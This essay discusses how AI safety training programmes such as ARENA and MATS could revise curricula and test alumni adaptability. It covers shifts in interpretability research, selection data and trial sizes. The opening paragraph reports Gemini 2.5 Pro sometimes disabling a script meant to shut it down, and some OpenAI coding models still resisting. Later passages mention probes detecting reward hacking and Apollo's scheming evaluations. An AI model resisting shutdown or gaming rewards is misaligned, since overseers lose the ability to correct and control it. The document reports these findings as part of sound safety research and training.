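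Another example needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it had been told to finish its tasks as well as to allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. (Other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.)

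Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read a model's words may miss more.

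The ARENA participant's question about whether interpretability should get less time was therefore reasonable. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), which also covers policy and economics, gives the subject half of one of its 13 lectures. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept studying models' internals and changed what they were trying to learn, so ARENA has more reason to change what it teaches in the interpretability week than to shorten the week.

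Some of the skills such a week teaches have become more useful. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is earning rewards by cheating. At least one abandoned skill, studying individual neurons, may also return. Many early interpretability researchers gave it up because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, a famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread this evidence and can now understand most neurons directly.

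| Skill | Use after the shift | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments that could refute a hypothesis | Kept | Google DeepMind applies it to prompts as well as internals |
| Linear probes | Increased | Goodfire's detector of cheating |
| Steering | Increased | Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Training sparse autoencoders | Reduced | Google DeepMind now values them mainly for finding things nobody thought to look for |
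| Tracing circuits in very small models | Reduced | Google DeepMind thinks the findings too often fail to carry over |
| Studying single neurons | Reduced earlier, may recover | Cammarata's hypothesis |

Probes and sparse autoencoders both need a model whose internal activity people can read, so a designer could not have predicted these results by asking what each method assumes about AI systems. Probes are quick to learn and did useful jobs, while autoencoders took far more effort and often performed worse than simpler methods. A designer should therefore also ask whether a method has outperformed a simpler one on a task that somebody cares about.

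Not everyone agrees that the field moved in the right direction. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter worried that newcomers would give up on a deep understanding of intelligence before they knew what they were giving up. That worry is a good reason to keep a short lesson on what complete reverse-engineering was meant to achieve, even in a course that no longer trains people to attempt it. Another commenter had doubted interpretability for years and thought its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable. This suggests that programmes could have listened to critics sooner, though some of the field's simpler methods have since proved useful.

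### How far this stands in for a paradigm change

The shift in interpretability was an easy change of agenda within one paradigm. The researchers still worked on LLMs, and their new methods were mostly simpler than their old ones. Whole teams moved together, so nobody had to find a new employer or mentor. If experienced researchers had struggled even with this, retraining people after a paradigm change would look hopeless. Their success is only weak evidence that such retraining would work.

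The table probably also overstates how much would survive a larger change. Steering and probing became more valuable because LLMs remained the systems that mattered. On a model like CodeBot, both would need frequent refitting. Designing experiments is the only skill that clearly does not depend on LLMs.

Google DeepMind expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current LLMs if they come soon, and thinks that a strategy of trying hard to understand the most advanced models of the day would adapt to later changes of paradigm. It also admits that "much of what the mech interp community does anyway doesn't transfer well". It is in effect betting that its researchers can retrain, and they have unusually good access to new systems. Alumni outside the leading companies may see a new kind of system months after they do.

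### When to revise

A programme should decide in advance which events will make it change the syllabus, and by how much. Otherwise it tends to follow whichever recent paper got the most attention. The following rules are a reasonable starting point, although nobody has tested them.

1. **A better version of a tool appears.** Change the code and leave the lesson alone. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. It can directly replace the J-lens, which Anthropic had introduced only recently, so a course on the older tool needs a new download and perhaps a sentence of explanation.
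2. **A method fails to replicate, or loses to a simpler one on a real task.** At the next course, cut it to a short exercise on why it failed. One failure on one task is enough for a warning in the notes, but removing a topic should take failures on several tasks or by separate teams.
3. **Employers ask for something different.** Add a skill if at least two unrelated employers want it and new staff would be slow to learn it at work.
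4. **A leading developer releases a new kind of system.** Within two weeks, check every item on the syllabus against the new system and tell alumni which of their methods may no longer work. This is the only event on the list that should release the reserve.

Whatever the reason for adding a day of material, the programme should remove a day of something else.

An employer may still hire for a skill after making that work a lower priority. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that evaluations of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, had become the company's second priority. The company wanted to study whether and how scheming will arise in future models, which tests of today's models can't settle. But the same announcement advertised a job in evaluations, so a good response would be to keep teaching evaluation design and add an exercise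 on how a model's behaviour changes during training.

Participants' preferences are weaker evidence, because enjoyment can help people keep studying but doesn't show which skills they will need. In ARENA 8.0, nine of 26 people chose interpretability as their favourite part of the course and only one chose evaluations. Yet the group finished more confident in evaluations than in interpretability or reinforcement learning.

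A programme that follows fashion will keep replacing material it later needs. A designer who read about Gemini and the shutdown script in December 2025 might have dropped probes and taught trainees to read models' written reasoning instead. A year later, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes methods that look inside a model more urgent, including the probes the designer would have dropped.

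New tools can also arrive too late to teach well. On 7 May 2026, 18 days before ARENA 8.0 began, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. One language model writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from it. Anthropic had already used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and the team published code and trained versions for open models. The method was a strong candidate for a future course, but there was too little time to write an exercise, test it and decide what to remove from the syllabus. An optional evening session would have been enough for ARENA 8.0. Keeping old material in an archive, as Harvard does with its 2025 lectures, makes it easy to restore anything removed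 by mistake.

Waiting too long causes a different problem, because every cohort that learns an outdated method leaves with habits that someone must later correct. Google DeepMind's team felt that six months of early work on sparse autoencoders had taught it little about whether the method would achieve its original purpose. Researchers still disagree about this, so a course that waited for the whole field to agree would have waited much longer. In its own projects, the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether a new direction is promising, and drops it if there are no signs of progress. A programme could similarly give a doubtful topic one more cohort, and decide beforehand what result would justify keeping it.

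### When retraining fails

Retraining fails if the change is faster than the response. Writing the course might take between 15 weeks, as at ARENA, and seven months, as at Neuromatch. The training might take another six weeks to six months, the range Anthropic (2026) offers in a new residency for professors, founders and senior engineers moving into AI research. The total is about 5 to 13 months, if somebody starts writing on the day of the change. If Steven Byrnes is right that the step from prototype to superintelligence could be very short, a well-staffed company might complete it before the first alumni finish their course.

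Retraining also fails if there is nobody to learn from. Anthropic does not require its residents to know machine learning, because it thinks that experienced people's judgement about what to research is increasingly what matters, and that they can learn the rest. Many of its senior researchers started in physics, mathematics or neuroscience. But each resident gets time for self-study and a mentor who already understands the systems. After a paradigm change, the people with that understanding might all work for the company that built the new system, and might have no experience of safety research. A programme can prepare by paying a few researchers who study robots, world models or reward-driven agents to teach a session each year, so that it already knows whom to ask for help.

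Alumni may also be unwilling to move. Wiblin, in his interview with Neel Nanda, says interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of those people now have publications, reputations and perhaps jobs that depend on particular methods. Leaving is hardest for the most successful, whose help in teaching others would be most valuable. Anthropic's residency pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so three months cost about $90,000 to $125,000 per person, compared with the $18,000 allowed by the reserve calculated above.

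Most programmes can't match those salaries, but they can make moving less risky. Google DeepMind's researchers changed direction as a team, with their employer's support, and explained publicly why their earlier work had disappointed them. A programme could offer refresher courses to whole teams, so nobody has to be the first to admit that their speciality is losing value. Part-time courses would let people keep their salaries while they learn. But 14 Saturdays over a winter amount to less than three weeks of full-time study, which is enough to learn new tools but probably not a new kind of AI system.

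## Testing whether the training would survive a change

Every hedge a training programme makes against a paradigm change depends on a guess about how quickly its graduates would catch up. Programmes collect plenty of data on their trainees, but hardly any of it helps check that guess.

### What course and alumni surveys measure

ARENA surveyed the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 before the first day and on the last. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of their own competence rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. These are good results for a five-week course, but participants were rating themselves on the subjects they had just studied, and there was no comparison group to show how far similar people would have progressed alone.

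Ratings taken on the last day are also likely to be generous, because the exercises are still fresh and most participants have enjoyed themselves. Confidence in building a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning agent that participants had studied only two weeks earlier, rose by 4.6 points, compared with 3.0 for reinforcement learning as a whole. People may also use the scale differently once they discover how much there is to know. To check for this, ARENA asked participants to look back at their first answers. Most thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated.

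Job records are even weaker evidence of adaptability. Six participants left ARENA 8.0 with confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, but all six had their offers before the course began.

Alumni surveys are also limited because people choose whether to answer. When MATS surveyed its first four cohorts in 2024, 46% replied, and 78% of those were working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. People who have left the field or failed to find work probably reply less often, so the true share is more likely to be below 78% than above it.

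A later MATS survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS treats its results as an upper bound. MATS writes that alumni credited connections and a stronger CV more than direct skill development, but its own table contradicts this. Research and technical skill ranks first there with 32 mentions, against 30 for the CV and 24 for connections. Neither survey appears to have asked what happened when someone's line of research lost its value.

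### What MATS found in its selection data

A programme could also try to select adaptable people. The best evidence on how well selection works comes from MATS (2026), a 10 May analysis of five cohorts. It names no author, and no signed version seems to have appeared, so it is best treated as an internal working document.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. If one successful and one unsuccessful applicant were picked at random, the successful one would have the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among the people who became fellows, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in three cohorts.

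Other parts of the application did somewhat better. According to the summary, application features explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings. That is a fair upper estimate, even though MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives figures of 8%, 34% and 26% for the three cohorts. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows, and the last two calculations used roughly seven to nine features. That many irrelevant features would appear to explain 11% to 17% of the variation by chance. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives different sample sizes for two of the cohorts.

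Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, but not on adaptability. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores, so mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to score that fellow higher on everything. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts. If mentors judge fellows against each other, the average would barely change even if a new syllabus made everyone better.

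If selectors can predict so little about how people will do in a few months of research on familiar systems, they are unlikely to be able to tell from a CV who will cope with an unfamiliar system years later. The most consistent predictor MATS found was a publication record, which mainly shows that someone has done well in a field they already know.

### Why the coding test may be better than it looks

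Coding ability may still matter despite the missing correlation, because MATS could compare scores with ratings only for people it had admitted, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Most applicants with very low scores never became fellows, so nobody saw how they would have done. Those admitted despite a low score probably had other strengths, which hide the effect of the score.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that among all applicants, coding scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, the rest of the application has a correlation of 0.5, and the two predictors are uncorrelated. If the programme adds them with equal weight and admits the top tenth, the correlation between coding scores and performance among those admitted would be about −0.05, even though the test was useful for choosing them. The three MATS correlations average about −0.09, so the data are compatible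 with a moderately useful test as well as a useless one.

The same problem affects MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which compared application scores with scores on a five-hour engineering test that the megastream set. The correlation was 0.05 among 87 people, all of whom had already passed several rounds of selection. MATS expects the correlation would be higher among applicants in general.

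Admitting people regardless of their scores would solve the problem. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* reports that a Yale student group for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, found no evidence after two years that its interview scores predicted how engaged its fellows became. The group then admitted everyone it interviewed. MATS has about 2,200 applicants for 120 places, so it could not admit everyone, but it could fill a few places by lottery from all applicants above a minimum standard.

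A programme that wants to select for adaptability should test it directly. MATS has already moved some way from standard coding tests. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, by a successful applicant, describes a newer test of about an hour and a half that involved using an AI assistant to write evaluations of LLM outputs. A test of adaptability could give applicants the manual for a tool none of them has used, then change how the tool behaves halfway through. The programme should record the scores for several cohorts without using them to reject anyone. This would avoid restricting the range of the scores and let the programme check whether the test predicts anything before it affects people's careers.

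### Timing people on a system they were not taught

The most informative test of whether training would survive a paradigm change is how long trainees take to become useful on a system the course didn't cover. ARENA, for example, could randomly split a cohort into two equal groups. One group would spend three days on exercises in adapting a method from one kind of AI system to another, while the other spent those days on more practice with LLMs. In the final project week, everyone would work on a system new to both groups, such as a robot that learns by trial and error.

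The organisers have to define "useful" before they start. One reasonable standard is that a trainee has reproduced a known result, found a fault the organisers planted in an experiment, and proposed a next experiment that a specialist in the system would be willing to run. The specialists who judge this should not know which half a trainee was in. Some trainees won't finish within the week, and leaving them out would make whichever half had more failures look better than it was, so the organisers should compare the share of each half that has finished by the end of each day.

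Everyone needs the same AI assistant and the same budget for using it. Otherwise the test may mostly measure who had the better assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they did later without it. When they worked alone, those who had earlier asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. People chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. To check what trainees themselves understand, the organisers could have each of them explain their diagnosis of the fault for half an hour without AI.

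Using the project week matters because a separate five-day test would delay everyone's work. Under the break-even model's illustrative values, a hedge is worth nine days over a three-year horizon if retraining is quick, and the delay would use up more than half of them.

The organisers should also set both halves a task on an ordinary LLM. If the trainees who practised moving between systems do worse on it, the programme may be preparing them for systems that never arrive and leaving them less prepared for the ones they will work on.

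### Testing again after six months

An advantage in the final week of a course may not last. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 120 people in which those who studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later. A test on the final day could have missed this gap.

Six months is a practical interval between tests for safety trainees. By then they have started jobs or new projects and forgotten much of what they don't use, but a programme can usually still find them. The second test should use a different unfamiliar system, because trainees will have learned something about the first one while being tested on it.

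MATS is well placed to run a delayed test, in which outsiders would grade fellows' new work after a gap. About 75% of its fellows stay on for at least six months, according to *Applying to MATS*. The test would combine two things MATS has already done. It has surveyed and interviewed 18 people about five months after a programme, and it has had alumni grade fellows' research plans, which received a median score of 76 out of 100.

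Fellows need a mentor's endorsement and a successful review to get an extension, so testing only those who stay would leave out many of the people who struggled. A programme should pay everyone to return for a day, including those who have left AI safety, and report how many from each half came back.

### Following alumni through a change of agenda

Both of these tests use artificial tasks. A programme can also observe what alumni do when their own research agenda loses support, and the recent shift in interpretability is an opportunity to do so.

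The programme would start with everyone who was working on sparse autoencoders in, say, early 2025. It would record how many months each person took to move to a different research agenda and produce something there that people outside their team used. It could then compare alumni whose training covered several kinds of system with those who had learned only current tools. The count must include people who left the field. Some people may have had good reasons to stay with autoencoders, so staying does not necessarily show a failure to adapt.

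Tracking alumni through public records would make the results depend less on who answers a survey. In the discussion of its 2024 survey, MATS said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* labelled the projects at four fellowships by research theme. Labelling each alumnus's work the same way every year would show who had moved to a different theme and when.

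This evidence would be realistic but hard to interpret, because alumni choose their own courses and employers. Success would also be weaker evidence than failure, because a change of agenda is a much easier test than a change of paradigm.

### How many people a test needs

Small groups can reveal only large differences. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is approximately:

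*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

*d* is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people within a group typically differ. The 2.8 is 1.96, from the 5% level, plus 0.84, from the 80% chance. If people took 30 hours on average to become useful, with a standard deviation of 10 hours, a *d* of 1.1 would mean saving 11 hours.

| People in each group | Smallest difference a test would usually detect | Share of the comparison group that the average hedged trainee would beat |
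|---|---|---|
| 13 (one ARENA cohort) | 1.1 standard deviations | 86% |
| 26 (two cohorts) | 0.78 | 78% |
| 52 (four cohorts) | 0.55 | 71% |
| 174 (more than 13 cohorts) | 0.3 | 62% |

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 software developers found a difference of 0.738 standard deviations between those with and without access to an AI assistant. A trial of that size would detect a true effect that large about three times in four. But three days of different exercises would probably have a smaller effect, so a trial with a single ARENA cohort would likely miss it.

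A positive result from one cohort would also be misleading, because it would exaggerate a small effect. With 13 people in each group, a measured difference must be about 0.8 or more to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3, any significant result in the right direction would be more than two and a half times that size.

Pooling four cohorts would take ARENA about a year at its recent pace. Because the syllabus would change during that time, each cohort needs its own random split, and the analysis should compare people only within their cohort. A short learning task before the course would make the test more sensitive. If its results correlated at 0.6 with the final ones, adjusting for them would reduce the smallest detectable difference by a fifth, from 0.55 to 0.44. Dropout would make the test less sensitive. If a fifth of the people failed to return after six months,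 the smallest detectable difference without that adjustment would rise from 0.55 to about 0.61.

Even four cohorts could not rule out a small loss of productivity in present work. In the break-even calculation, a 5% loss cancelled most of a hedge's value. If the standard deviation of productivity between people is 30% of the average, detecting a 5% loss would take more than 550 people in each group. A programme that reports "no significant loss" from a test of 104 people has therefore not shown that its hedge leaves productivity unchanged.

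### A checklist for funders

A funder can ask a programme that claims to be robust for evidence on each of these points.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The course prepares people for more than current LLMs | A written list of what each method assumes, and exercises on a system that breaks some of those assumptions | The programme says it teaches fundamentals, but every exercise uses an LLM |
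| Trainees become useful on unfamiliar systems sooner | A timed test against a randomly chosen comparison group, with the standard set in advance | A large enough test finds no difference; self-ratings count neither way |
| The advantage lasts | A second test after six months, with at least 80% of each group returning | The gap disappears |
| The result isn't luck | A published calculation of the numbers needed, and the same result in later cohorts | One significant result among several measures, or a failed repeat |
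| The training made the difference, not selection | People admitted by the same process, then divided by lot | The gap disappears after allowing for scores on a learning task before the course |
| Alumni adapt to real changes | Dates and outputs for nearly all alumni whose agenda lost support, including those who left the field | Most of them produced nothing on a new agenda within a year |
| Present work doesn't suffer | Both groups do about equally well on an LLM task, and the programme states how large a loss it could have missed | Hedged trainees do worse, or employers report gaps in basic skills |
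| The hedge is worth its delay | The catch-up time saved, multiplied by the chance of a change, outweighs the time added to the course | Months of extra study save only weeks of catching up |

No programme appears to have run the timed test, so a funder that required every item now would have no one to fund. A small programme can produce the list of assumptions within days, but it can't recruit 104 people for a trial. A funder that supports several programmes could pay for a shared test instead. It could take one ARENA cohort of 26 and 78 of the 120 fellows in a MATS cohort, and randomly split the participants from each programme into two equal groups. This would provide 52 people per group within a single season.
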